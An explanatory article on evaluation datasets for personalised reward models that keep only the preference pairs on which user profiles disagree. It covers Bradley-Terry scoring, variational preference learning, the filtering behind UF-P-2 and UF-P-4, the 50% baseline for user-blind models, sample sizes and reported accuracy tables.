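# Evaluation datasets that keep only the comparisons on which two user profiles disagree

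## Preference pairs, user profiles and the models under test

A personalised reward model predicts which of two language model responses a particular person would choose. Developers want such models because people want different things from an assistant, such as longer or shorter explanations, and a chatbot that follows one standard will serve some of them badly. Researchers test personalised reward models on recorded choices, but many of those choices are ones almost anybody would make, so a model can predict them without any information about the person. Some evaluation datasets therefore keep only the comparisons on which two users choose differently.

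Each example in these datasets is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the response that a given user chooses. A reward model takes a prompt *x* and a response *y* and returns a single number *r(x, y)*, which should be higher the more people like the response. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs this number. Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they first fit the reward model to many preference pairs and then train a language model to write responses that score well.

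The link between scores and choices comes from a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If A and B are two responses to the prompt *x*, the probability that a user chooses A is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts *r* until the choices in the data are as probable as the model can make them.

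### One reward for two users

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, illustrate the trouble with this set-up by means of two groups of users, one that likes detailed responses and one that likes concise ones. Take a member of each: Ruth, who wants detail, and Jonas, who wants brevity. Both look at the same prompt with a long response A and a short response B. Ruth chooses A and Jonas chooses B. A single reward function has only one quantity to fit here, the gap *d = r(x, A) − r(x, B)*, and its loss on the two labels is

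$$-\log \sigma(d) - \log \sigma(-d)$$

Raising *d* makes Ruth's choice more probable and Jonas's less probable, and the sum is smallest at *d* = 0. The fitted model therefore gives the two responses even odds, although neither Ruth nor Jonas is undecided. If seven users in ten share Ruth's taste, the best fit moves to σ(*d*) = 0.7, or *d* ≈ 0.85, and the model ranks the long response first for everybody, including Jonas.

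The Bradley-Terry formula allows for some randomness in people's choices, so the model treats a stable disagreement between two people as noise in the choices of one. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, compare this to assuming a single user whose preferences are the population's average. In their example, 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. A system that cannot distinguish between users can always give the majority's response, which leaves 49% of them unhappy every time, or give each response in proportion to its support, which leaves everybody unhappy about half of the time.

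They also use a small game to measure the value of knowing the user. Let *p* be the probability that a given user prefers A. A player who must pick a response before meeting the user does best by following the average preference, and succeeds with probability max(E[*p*], 1 − E[*p*]), where E is the average over users. A player who picks after meeting the user succeeds with probability E[max(*p*, 1 − *p*)], which is never lower. If the user is equally likely to be Ruth or Jonas, the first player succeeds half of the time and the second always succeeds. When every user leans the same way, the two probabilities are equal. Knowing the user therefore helps only on pairs that split the users, and this is the argument for filtering an evaluation set to keep only those pairs.

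### Bringing the user in

The repair is to give the reward function a third argument, the user *u*:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x, u) = \sigma\big(r(x,A,u) - r(x,B,u)\big)$$

The gap can now be positive for Ruth and negative for Jonas. A user-blind model lacks the third argument, so it scores responses without any information about the user.

The user profile *u* is anything that represents a user's preferences, such as past choices, a written description, a rubric, or a rule that scores responses. The model may receive a different profile from the one that produced the labels. Poddar and colleagues built the dataset UF-P-2 from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses with separate scores for helpfulness, honesty and two other qualities. UF-P-2 has two users, one who chooses the more helpful response and one who chooses the more honest. Instead of the user's rule, the model under test receives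 a handful of the user's earlier labelled choices (the context pairs) and has to infer the preference from them.

Personalised models differ mainly in how they use the profile. The simplest method is to train a separate reward model on each user's choices alone. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *When Personalization Meets Reality* that, with enough data, this should in theory give the best possible personalisation. It was a strong baseline in their comparison of eight methods on three datasets, though a method that pooled data across users beat it by up to 6%. Because each model learns nothing from other users' choices, a new user with few recorded choices gets a poor model.

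A shared model with a user embedding trains one network on everyone's data and gives each user a short vector of numbers, the embedding, which training adjusts along with the network. A cruder variant puts a user ID in front of the prompt. One method in the comparison by Dong and colleagues trains on a weighted sum of two losses, one for the particular user and one for a generic user, so that the model learns both individual and shared preferences. In the version by Barreto and colleagues, the shared network computes a list of features of each response, *φ(x, y)*, and the user's embedding is a list of weights *w*, one per feature. The reward is the weighted sum of the features. If one feature tracked length, Ruth's weight on it would be positive and Jonas's negative.

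For a new user, the features stay frozen and only the weights need fitting, by ordinary logistic regression. In experiments with synthetic raters, about 30 labelled pairs were enough for the model to adapt well. But the features have to be learned from data that distinguish between raters. When the same team refitted only the last layer of a trained user-blind model to each new user, accuracy stayed about the same.

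The remaining methods infer the user's preferences from context pairs at inference time. The simplest puts the pairs in a language model's prompt, sometimes after retrieving the three past comparisons most similar to the current question. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a model that turns the user's signals into a written persona and a scoring rubric before judging responses. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Context Is Not Enough* that models given the pairs only in their prompt often fail to register which response in each pair the user chose. Their method writes every context pair into a small set of the network's weights, adding a term for the chosen response and subtracting the matching term for the rejected one. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels in every pair therefore exactly reverses the resulting change in the score gap.

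### Variational preference learning, step by step

The best-known model of this family is variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced together with UF-P-2 and which later papers routinely use as a baseline. It treats whatever makes Ruth differ from Jonas as a hidden vector *z* and estimates that vector from their choices. With a language model it works like this:

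1. *Embed the responses.* A pretrained language model converts each prompt and response in the user's context pairs into a vector. Poddar and colleagues used eight context pairs per prediction on UF-P-2.
2. *Encode the labelled pairs.* A small network merges the two vectors of a pair, along with the information on which response the user chose, into one. An attention layer then combines the whole set of pairs into a mean μ and a spread σ, which together describe a bell-shaped distribution over possible values of *z*.
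3. *Draw the latent vector.* The draw has the form *z* = μ + σ ⊙ ε, where ε is standard random noise and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry; *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026), a later variant, spells this out. The spread expresses how much doubt a few choices leave about the person. At test time one can do without the randomness: the implementation in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) sets the spread to zero and uses the mean.
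4. *Condition the reward on it.* A second small network receives *z* joined to the embedding of a new prompt and response, and outputs *r(x, y, z)*. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two such rewards into a predicted choice.

The encoder and the reward network train together. Ideally the objective would average over every possible *z*, but that integral is intractable, so VPL maximises a lower bound on it:

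$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_u)}\big[\log P(A \succ B \mid x, z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here *D<sub>u</sub>* is the user's set of context pairs and *q* is the distribution that the encoder produces from it. The first term increases as the model gets better at predicting the user's choices. The second term, weighted by β, penalizes moving *q* away from a default distribution *p(z)*, which discourages the encoder from overfitting to individuals. The encoder is not given the types of user in advance, and it learns to separate users like Ruth from users like Jonas only because that makes their choices easier to predict.

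The penalty mattered little in the language experiments of Poddar and colleagues. They set β to 0.0001 on one dataset and to zero on the UltraFeedback datasets, which removes the second term. On larger datasets, they found it essential to repeat each training pair four or eight times, each time with a fresh sample of the same user's context pairs.

Once VPL is trained, a new user only needs to label a few pairs, and no weights change. The choice of pairs matters. If Ruth and Jonas both compare a sound answer with a garbled one, they give the same label, which doesn't help the encoder tell them apart. Poddar and colleagues therefore removed the pairs on which the two users agree from both the context and test data in UF-P-2. In simulated robot tasks, they also selected the questions whose answers would narrow down *z* the most, which gave the same performance with half as many questions.

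VPL can also fail by not using *z*, since the reward network already receives the full prompt and response and may fit the data reasonably well without it. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) identify this as posterior collapse, a known problem of variational models. They observed it at every value of β they tried on UF-P-4, the four-user version of the dataset. A collapsed VPL is in effect a user-blind model. On UF-P-2, Kim and Kim found VPL hardly better than a user-blind model, as did Wang and colleagues, although the original paper had reported a large advantage. The three teams used different base models and training settings, so the later results do not refute the earlier one. But they mean that a model's design is poor evidence that it personalises, and that personalisation has to be tested.

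### What a test set with mostly agreed pairs can measure

An ordinary test set is badly suited to testing whether a model adapts to different users, because the users can agree on most of its comparisons. In Pets, another dataset from Poddar and colleagues, two groups of users choose between sentences about four kinds of animal. Both groups like birds best and rabbits least, but they disagree about dogs and cats. They therefore agree on five of the six possible kinds of comparison. A model with no information about the user can learn those five and guess the sixth. Such a model scored about 95% on the full set, but 63% when only the dog-and-cat pairs were left.

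Human annotators' preferences overlap in much the same way. Dong and colleagues found that, among five people who had chosen between summaries of Reddit posts, the majority's choice matched each individual's between 81% and 87% of the time. A model that had learned the majority view perfectly would predict each person's choices with that accuracy without any information about the five.

Barreto and colleagues show that where users agree, a model that ignores differences between them is often the better option, because a model that allows for those differences may need more training examples to reach the same error. However, on a mixed set, which contains both agreed pairs and conflicting pairs (those on which two user profiles make opposite choices), a high score may come from a model that has learned its users' tastes or from one that has no information about them. Scoring the models on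 a conflict-only set, which keeps only the conflicting pairs, removes this ambiguity.

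## How pairs are filtered so that users disagree on each one

Building a conflict-only set is mostly a matter of discarding pairs from a larger collection. For two users, the procedure has six steps:

1. *Form the pairs.* Collect prompts with at least two responses each, and pair the responses up.
2. *Obtain both users' choices.* Each user profile has to judge the same pair. If the profile is a scoring rule *s<sub>u</sub>*, the user chooses A when the gap *g<sub>u</sub>* = *s<sub>u</sub>*(A) − *s<sub>u</sub>*(B) is positive, and B when it is negative.
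3. *Drop ties.* If either gap is zero, that user has no choice for a model to predict.
4. *Drop agreements.* Remove every pair on which both users choose the same response.
5. *Label the remaining pairs.* Each conflicting pair enters the dataset twice, once with each user's label.
6. *Split by pair.* Put both copies of a pair in the training data or both in the test data.

When both profiles are scoring rules, dropping ties and agreements comes down to a single condition, *g*₁*g*₂ < 0. Three invented pairs show the possible outcomes for the helpfulness and honesty users of UF-P-2, with both qualities rated from 1 to 5:

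| Prompt | Helpfulness of A, B | Honesty of A, B | Product of the gaps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on my cover letter | 4, 3 | 3, 5 | 1 × (−2) = −2 | Keep: one user chooses A, the other B |
| Explain compound interest | 5, 3 | 4, 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | Drop: both users choose A |
| Suggest a weekend trip | 4, 4 | 5, 3 | 0 × 2 = 0 | Drop: tie on helpfulness |

In the cover-letter pair, response A might suggest many improvements but flatter the writer, while response B might be blunt about the letter's faults but suggest fewer improvements. For the weekend trip, a coin toss could break the tie, but half the time it would create a disagreement that neither rating supports.

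### Keeping a pair's two labels together

Splitting by pair matters because the two labels of a conflicting pair determine each other. If a developer shuffles all the labels individually and sets aside 10% for testing, then for about nine in ten test labels, the training data contains the opposite label for the same prompt and responses. A personalised model can memorise that the helpfulness user chose A and infer that the honesty user chose B, without learning anything about honesty. A user-blind model that has memorised A gets the test label wrong, so it can score well below chance.

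Splitting by prompt is stricter than splitting by pair. Four responses to a prompt make six possible pairs, and two of those pairs can share a response, so a split by pair may put the same text in both the training and test sets. Wang and colleagues use separate target prompts for training and testing. Their version of UF-P-2 has 7,516 training samples and 832 test samples, or 3,758 and 416 pairs if each pair has two labels. They also reserve 100 pairs from which to draw the users' context pairs, and they never train the model to predict the choices on those 100.

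### Pets and UF-P-2

Poddar and colleagues built one of their datasets, Pets, from scratch. They had GPT-4 write 100 sentences about each of the four animals, and they gave every example the same prompt, a request to talk about one kind of pet. To make an example, they drew two different animals and a sentence about each, then labelled the pair according to the ranking of one of the two user groups. The Full version of the dataset contains all six kinds of comparison, and the Divergent version contains only the dog-and-cat pairs, on which the groups differ. (In their code release, Poddar and colleagues call the Divergent version "controversial".)

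One of the sample data points shows what the filter removes. The user chooses a sentence about birds over one about cats, as a member of either group would. In the context pairs, the user prefers cats to dogs, which identifies the user's group, but a model can predict this choice without knowing the group. The example therefore belongs only in the Full version.

The labels in Pets are certain because the animals' ranks decide every comparison and no two animals tie. In UF-P-2, which draws on UltraFeedback, a user can be undecided on a pair. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) reports that UltraFeedback has 63,967 prompts from six existing collections. Each prompt has four responses from various language models, which GPT-4 scored for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. Poddar and colleagues started from about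 64,000 pairs, roughly one per prompt, and dropped those on which the two users agree or either is undecided. About 4,000 pairs remained, each with a label from both users.

That is about 6% of pairs. If the two ratings were independent and evenly spread over the five points, each user would choose A 40% of the time, B 40% of the time and tie otherwise, so 2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 32% of pairs would be conflicting. The real share is presumably so much lower because many ratings tie and because responses that score high for helpfulness tend to score high for honesty too.

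The way pairs are formed also affects how many remain after filtering. The binarised version of UltraFeedback, which many developers use for training, takes the response with the highest overall score as the chosen one and picks the rejected one at random from the other three. The chosen response will often score higher on both helpfulness and honesty. Someone looking for conflicts could instead form all six pairs for each prompt. This would give about 384,000 candidates, including many between responses of similar overall quality. Pairs from the same prompt would share responses, so the data would have to be split by prompt.

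Developers can also keep some agreed pairs and set the conflict share, the fraction of pairs that are conflicting. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) describes a comparison of helpfulness with honesty on UltraFeedback in which the experimenters control the number of conflicting pairs. Developers can then measure how a model's accuracy changes with the conflict share, which they cannot do with a single filtered set.

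### More than two users

UF-P-4 adds a user for instruction-following and one for truthfulness. Poddar and colleagues first removed the pairs on which all four users agree. Then they removed from each user's data the pairs whose two responses that user rates equally, which left about 7,500 pairs per user. A tie therefore removes only that user's label for the pair in UF-P-4, while in UF-P-2 it removes the whole pair.

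This procedure can keep pairs on which no two users prefer different responses. Suppose three users choose A and the fourth rates the responses equally. Unless the first step counts a tie as agreement, it keeps the pair because the four users do not all choose A. The second step then deletes the fourth user's label, leaving three identical ones. A developer can prevent this by dropping the ties first and then checking for disagreement among the remaining labels.

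Even without ties, two users in UF-P-4 may agree on a given comparison. Four users form six pairs, of which three disagree if the vote splits three to one and four disagree if it splits two to two. On a three-to-one split, a user-blind model that gives the majority's answer is right for three of the four users, so it can score higher on these comparisons than on those in UF-P-2.

With more than two users, no preference pair can make every user disagree with every other, because there are only two responses and at least two of any three users must choose the same one. A developer can instead build a separate conflict-only set for each pair of users and report a score for each set. This preserves the strict two-user rule and shows which users a model fails to tell apart. The number of sets grows quickly, from six for four users to 4,950 for a hundred.

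For large groups, a minimum share of dissenters is more practical. If *k* of *K* users choose A, the rule keeps the pair when the smaller camp is large enough:

$$\frac{\min(k,\; K-k)}{K} \geq \delta$$

With four users, δ = 25% is the same as dropping unanimous pairs, and δ = 50% keeps only the even splits. The fraction of user pairs that disagree is *k*(*K* − *k*) divided by *K*(*K* − 1)/2. With a hundred users, that fraction is 2% for a single dissenter, 42% for a 70 to 30 split, and just over 50% for an even split, which is the maximum.

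Requiring only that at least one user disagree also removes fewer pairs as users are added. If every user independently had a 5% chance of departing from the usual choice on a pair, two users would disagree on about 10% of pairs, and four users would fail to be unanimous on about 19%. With a hundred users, 99% of pairs would have a dissenter, so the filter would remove almost nothing. This is partly why UF-P-4 is larger than UF-P-2. If the helpfulness and honesty users disagree on a pair, the four users cannot be unanimous, so the UF-P-4 rule keeps every pair that the UF-P-2 rule keeps, plus others.

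Later papers have used the same names for differently filtered data. Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *CoPL*, simulate 10,000 users, divided evenly among the preference groups, each of whom labels only a few pairs. They take the pairs for both their two-group and four-group experiments from UF-P-4, so their version of UF-P-2 includes pairs on which the helpfulness and honesty groups agree. We can infer that these make up nearly half of the test pairs from the accuracy they report, on agreed pairs, conflicting pairs and all pairs, for a model that does not distinguish between users.

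The dataset's size also varies between papers. The version of UF-P-4 used by Wang and colleagues has 17,400 labelled samples across four users, or about 4,350 per user, while Poddar and colleagues report 7,500 per user. A reader comparing scores from two papers should check the filtering rule and the number of pairs, since both can differ between versions with the same name.

### How large a difference counts as a choice

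In UF-P-2, a lead of one point on a five-point scale counts as a choice. A developer can require a larger lead by setting a margin *m*. A user then chooses A only if A's rating minus B's is at least *m*, and B only if it is at most −*m*. Anything in between is a tie. With *m* = 2, the cover-letter pair is removed because its helpfulness ratings differ by only one point.

Margins shrink a conflict-only set quickly because both users have to meet them. With the independent, evenly spread ratings from the earlier calculation, raising *m* from 1 to 2 would reduce the share of conflicting pairs from 32% to about 12%. If Wang and colleagues' 416 test pairs shrank in the same proportion, about 150 would be left. If each pair counts as one observation, the standard error of an accuracy score on 416 pairs is at most about 2.5 percentage points. On 150 pairs it can reach 4 points, enough to hide the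 difference between many competing methods.

A margin helps because small differences in ratings are unreliable. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) cites UltraFeedback's own figure of 59–68% agreement with human judges, so a one-point lead may be no more than a rating error, and a filter that searches for disagreement will pick up such errors. But a margin also excludes slight preferences, which people often have. It may also make the test easier, since responses that differ by two or more points on both qualities probably differ in ways a model can readily detect. Where the ratings allow it, it is better to keep every conflicting pair, store the two gaps, and report accuracy separately for narrow and wide gaps.

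The meaning of a margin depends on the rating scale. In the PRISM data, people rate responses from 1 to 100, and *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* describes removing pairs that a user rated less than 10% apart. Exact ties are rare on such a fine scale, and a one-point difference is weak evidence of a preference. Barreto and colleagues used eight public reward models as stand-ins for users on UltraFeedback and applied no margin. Each model chose the first response if its score was higher by any amount, and the second otherwise. Such scores almost never tie exactly, so every simulated user prefers one response on practically every pair, even when its two scores are nearly equal.

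If the reward models are trained with the Bradley-Terry formula, a margin of 2 for both users keeps only pairs on which each user would make the recorded choice at least 88% of the time, provided that the models' probabilities are accurate. A fixed margin is less meaningful across reward models whose scores cover different ranges, because it removes more pairs for a model whose scores are closer together.

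However, large gaps alone do not make a pair conflicting. *MAPES* (2026) presents a selection method for UltraFeedback as conflict-aware, but the method is meant to find training data for one specialised model per value. It takes 36,000 pairs whose chosen response is already known and measures how far that response leads on each of the four qualities. It assigns each pair to the quality with the widest lead and discards the pair if the chosen response leads on none. If the chosen response is two points more helpful and one point more honest, the pair goes to the helpfulness model, even though the helpfulness and honesty users would both choose that response. The result is a mixed set, which would need the agreement filter before it could serve as a conflict-only set.

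### What filtering does to the mix of topics

Some topics probably produce more conflicts than others, so keeping only the conflicting pairs changes the mix of topics in the test. UltraFeedback's sources include TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions, and FalseQA, whose questions rest on false premises. A response to a false premise can accept it and seem helpful, or correct the user and seem honest, so helpfulness and honesty probably conflict more often on these questions than on coding tasks, where a working solution scores well on both.

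Even a small source of prompts can make up a large share of the filtered set. Suppose 10% of the prompts are trick questions, and 20% of the pairs on these prompts are conflicting, compared with only 4% elsewhere. The overall yield is 5.6%, close to that of UF-P-2, but trick questions make up 36% of the filtered set. A model that has learned how honest answers to trick questions differ from helpful ones would gain an advantage that has little to do with its general ability to personalise.

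Stricter rules can distort the mix of topics further. Requiring a wide margin favours topics on which ratings vary a lot. Requiring a large share of users to dissent favours topics that divide the whole population over those on which a small minority has a firm and consistent taste. With four users who each judge by a different quality, as in UF-P-4, an even split requires two qualities to favour one response and two to favour the other. Requiring such a split excludes topics on which only one quality's ratings tend to differ from the rest.

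A developer can detect these shifts by comparing each source's share of the data before and after filtering, and correct them by discarding pairs from the over-represented sources. This again shrinks the dataset. In *MAPES*, balancing the four values (not the topics) reduced 36,000 pairs to 22,000, and a similar reduction would be a bigger problem for a set that starts with 4,000.

### Two users or two quality criteria?

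The users in UF-P-2 are better described as quality criteria than as people. Wang and colleagues describe them as preferences along different "response quality dimensions". Ruth's liking for detail and Jonas's for brevity are both reasonable. But few people want a less honest answer for its own sake, and someone who picks one may not have noticed the problem. When Poddar and colleagues discuss the social impact of their work, they have in mind equally valid perspectives, such as the collectivist and individualist values of different cultures. They turned to UltraFeedback's ratings because realistic preference data from diverse users did not yet exist at scale.

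Pairs on which the criteria conflict are still a sensible place to look for differences between people, if reasonable people can resolve those conflicts differently. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that the binarised version of UltraFeedback reduces four ratings to one verdict per prompt, and asks whether that verdict reflects a universal notion of quality or one value choice among several reasonable ones.

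But real users would weigh the criteria against each other. Let a user give weight *w* to helpfulness and 1 − *w* to honesty. In the cover-letter pair, response A leads by one point on helpfulness and trails by two on honesty, so the user chooses A only if

$$w \cdot 1 - (1-w) \cdot 2 > 0, \quad \text{that is, if } w > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Users with *w* = 0.6 and *w* = 0.3 have quite different priorities, yet both choose B. UF-P-2 counts the pair as conflicting because its users have the extreme weights of 1 and 0. With these extremes, the filter misses no conflict between users who weigh the two criteria in this way, because they would all choose the same response if both criteria favoured it. However, the filter also keeps many pairs on which more moderate users would agree.

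Another difficulty with UF-P-4 is that two of its four users represent closely related qualities, honesty and truthfulness. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* reports that, in an experiment with separate users for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, the learned rewards for honesty and truthfulness were less clearly separated. When two criteria mostly give the same ranking, their occasional disagreements are more likely to be rating errors, and a model that treats the two users alike loses little that would matter to a person.

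Building a more plausible set would mean starting with users who have different weights, computing their choices, and then applying the filter. Fewer pairs would pass, because two users would disagree on a pair only if their weights lay on opposite sides of its threshold.

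## Why conflict-only sets are harder than mixed ones

On a two-user conflict-only set, a user-blind model scores 50% however well it judges responses. Suppose Ruth chooses A, Jonas chooses B, and the test set contains both labels. Let *d* be the model's score for A minus its score for B. If *d* is positive, the model predicts A for both users, which is right for Ruth and wrong for Jonas. If *d* is negative, it predicts B for both, which is right for Jonas and wrong for Ruth. Its accuracy on the pair is therefore

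$$\frac{\mathbf{1}[d>0]+\mathbf{1}[d<0]}{2}=\frac{1}{2}\qquad (d\neq 0)$$

where **1**[·] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The same is true of every other pair, so the accuracy on the whole set is also 50%.

A model that ignores the user scores exactly 50% on a test set containing both users' labels for every pair, unless it gives two responses the same score, which normally counts as wrong for both users. Tossing a coin for each of 832 labels would also give 50% on average, but a typical result would be off by 1.7 percentage points. Wang and colleagues report that an ordinary reward model averaged 49.88% over three training runs on the 832 test labels of their UF-P-2. That is 415 correct labels, one short of half, which is what one tied pair per run would produce. The result also suggests that their test set contains both labels of every pair.

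Memorising the data doesn't help either, because the same prompt and responses appear with opposite labels. When Wang and colleagues trained two base models on UF-P-2 without context pairs, the models reached only 48% and 50% accuracy on the training data.

### What agreed pairs add to the score

On a mixed set, a user-blind model can also earn points on pairs where the users agree. If *c* is the conflict share and *s* is the model's accuracy on agreed pairs, it scores

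$$(1-c)\,s+\frac{c}{2}$$

With *c* = 1/6 and *s* = 90%, the user-blind model scores 83%. A personalised model that does equally well on agreed pairs, and correctly predicts a share *a* of the labels on conflicting pairs, scores (1 − *c*)*s* + *ca*. Filtering out the agreed pairs removes the first term for both models. This greatly lowers the user-blind model's score, but it would not lower the score of a model that predicted each user's choices perfectly.

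The formula also gives an upper bound on the conflict share, *c*, when a paper doesn't report it. Since *s* cannot exceed 100%, *c* is at most twice the user-blind model's error rate. For example, if an ordinary reward model scores 95% on a two-user test, at most 10% of the pairs are conflicting.

The 50% result assumes that the dataset includes both users' labels for each pair. Some datasets record only one user's choice per pair, and one group of users may supply more of the labels than the other. If that group supplies a share *m* of the labels on conflicting pairs, a model that always predicts the group's choice scores *m* on them, and *cm* replaces *c*/2 in the formula. Poddar and colleagues saw this behaviour in a simulated household task where five users ranked places for a robot to put a bowl. Most of them ranked the desk first, and the ordinary reward model learned to favour the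 desk for everybody. Weighting the two groups equally would bring the user-blind score on two-user conflicts back to 50%.

With four users, a user-blind model scores 50% on a two-to-two split. On a three-to-one split, it scores 75% if it picks the majority's response and 25% if it picks the dissenter's. Let *q* be the share of pairs that split three to one, and *t* the share of those on which the model picks the majority's response. Its accuracy is then

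$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{q}{2}\left(t-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

With *q* = 60% and *t* = 80%, the result is 59%. Developers know the baseline in advance for a two-user set, but they have to measure it for a four-user set such as UF-P-4, where it varies with the data and the model.

### How many test pairs a comparison needs

Suppose a personalised model scores 75% on conflicting pairs, 25 points more than a user-blind model, and the two do equally well on agreed pairs. On a mixed set where one-sixth of the pairs conflict (*c* = 1/6), the lead shrinks to about 4 points. At *c* = 6%, the share of UltraFeedback pairs that survived the filter for UF-P-2, the lead would be 1.5 points.

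A smaller lead takes more data to detect. If each model is tested on its own random sample of *n* pairs, with one randomly chosen user's label per pair, the usual approximation is

$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

Usually, though, both models judge the same pairs. What counts then is how often exactly one of them is right. Let *b* be the share of labels that only the personalised model predicts correctly, and *e* the share that only the user-blind model does. The lead is *b* − *e*, and

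$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{b+e-(b-e)^2}{(b-e)^2}$$

The table applies both formulas to the example, assuming 90% accuracy on agreed pairs, identical predictions on those pairs in the paired comparison, and unrelated errors on conflicting pairs.

| Conflict share | Lead on the whole set | Pairs per model, separate samples | Pairs, same sample for both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 points | 55 | 55 |
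| 50% | 12.5 points | 180 | 120 |
| 1/6 | 4.2 points | 1,120 | 370 |
| 6% | 1.5 points | 7,200 | 1,040 |

When the models are scored on separate samples, dividing the lead by six multiplies the required number of pairs by about 20. The number scales with the inverse square of the lead, which alone would multiply it by 36, but scores vary less from sample to sample when accuracy is high. When the models are scored on the same pairs, the agreed pairs cancel out because the models give the same answers on them, so the required number grows only a little faster than 1/*c*.

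Two models rarely give identical answers on pairs where the profiles agree. If they differ on 10% of those pairs, with neither more accurate overall, the paired comparison at *c* = 1/6 needs about 750 pairs instead of 370. These differences have nothing to do with personalisation, and keeping only the conflict pairs removes them.

Filtering does not much reduce the number of labels a developer has to collect, however. At a conflict share of 6%, a developer needs both users' choices on roughly 900 pairs to find 55 conflicting ones, which is not far below the 1,040 pairs that the paired comparison needs without a filter. The benefits are that the models run on fewer pairs and the score is easier to interpret. A developer who already has a mixed set with both users' labels can get the same benefits by reporting accuracy on its conflicting pairs separately.

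### The first results on Pets and UF-P

Poddar and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2024 by comparing VPL with an ordinary reward model and with distributional preference learning (DPL). DPL predicts a range of possible rewards for each response, so it can represent disagreement between people, but it has no information about which user is choosing. The table gives the three methods' accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs with GPT-2 as the base model.

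| Model | Pets (Full) | Pets (Divergent) | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 94.92 | 63.27 | 49.84 | 53.48 |
| DPL | 95.00 | 70.62 | 49.57 | 52.92 |
| VPL | 100 | 100 | 74.75 | 61.49 |

VPL beats the ordinary model by 5 points on the Full version of Pets and by 37 points on the Divergent version, although both versions test whether the model can tell dog lovers from cat lovers.

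The Pets scores fit the mixed-set formula once it allows for groups of unequal size. The users disagree on one of the six kinds of comparison, so *c* is about 1/6. With equal groups and no mistakes on agreed pairs, the ordinary model should score 5/6 + 1/12, or 91.7%, but it scores 94.92%. Poddar and colleagues explain that the datasets are imbalanced, so the baselines can beat guessing by fitting the larger group's preferences. The model's score would require that group to supply about 69.5% of the labels on dog-and-cat pairs, which is close to DPL's 70.62% on the Divergent version.

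The formula fits less well with the ordinary model's own score on that version, 63.27%, from which it predicts 93.9% on the full set. The model may have learned which animal the larger group prefers but still ranked some individual sentences in the wrong order. Poddar and colleagues also drew the pairs at random, so the share of dog-and-cat pairs in the test sample may have differed from one sixth.

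On UF-P-2, both user-blind methods score just under 50%, as the derivation predicts. A single run with the larger Llama 2 7B gave 76.41% for VPL and 47.17% for the ordinary model. Ties would have to occur on almost 6% of the pairs to put the ordinary model nearly 3 points below 50%, so it is more likely that some pairs had only one of their labels in the test set.

VPL is 75% accurate on UF-P-2, and misidentifying the user may account for only part of its error. In a separate check, Poddar and colleagues trained models on the choices of the honesty user alone, so there was no user to identify. The ordinary reward model scored 77.04% and VPL 77.16%. These pairs came from UF-P-4, so the scores are not a strict upper limit for UF-P-2, but they suggest that much of VPL's error there arises because it is hard to tell which response GPT-4 rated as more honest.

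The UF-P-4 scores are harder to interpret. VPL leads the ordinary model by 8 points there, compared with 25 on UF-P-2. With four users, VPL has to tell more preferences apart, and the context pairs can include comparisons on which some users agree. But a user-blind model can also earn points on the three-to-one splits, which leaves less for personalisation to add.

### Later scores on UF-P-2 and UF-P-4

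Wang and colleagues ran the most extensive recent comparison on these datasets in September 2026, testing nine methods. They used two small base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and gave each personalised method four context pairs per prediction. The UF-P-4 test set had 1,660 labels, about twice as many as UF-P-2's. Each cell below gives the accuracy in per cent with Qwen, then with Llama, averaged over three runs.

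| Method | How it uses the context pairs | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | Not at all | 49.88 / 49.92 | 58.35 / 58.47 |
| In-context learning | Puts them in the prompt | 53.33 / 51.88 | 60.46 / 60.08 |
| PLUS | Summarises them in words | 51.76 / 51.36 | 58.86 / 58.67 |
| GPO | Encodes them as vectors | 50.52 / 50.76 | 55.44 / 56.57 |
| VPL | Infers a hidden vector | 50.16 / 50.24 | 57.73 / 58.57 |
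| SPL | Same, with changes to prevent collapse | 52.68 / 50.60 | 58.80 / 59.20 |
| MRM | Fine-tunes a few weights per user | 69.55 / 70.71 | 59.40 / 62.29 |
| In-Place TTT | Updates weights by predicting text | 50.32 / 50.28 | 52.73 / 52.77 |
| P-TTT | Updates weights by comparing chosen and rejected responses | 75.40 / 74.48 | 64.00 / 64.60 |

P-TTT is Wang and colleagues' own method. SPL is a swap-guided method that Kim and Kim designed to prevent the collapse they had found in VPL.

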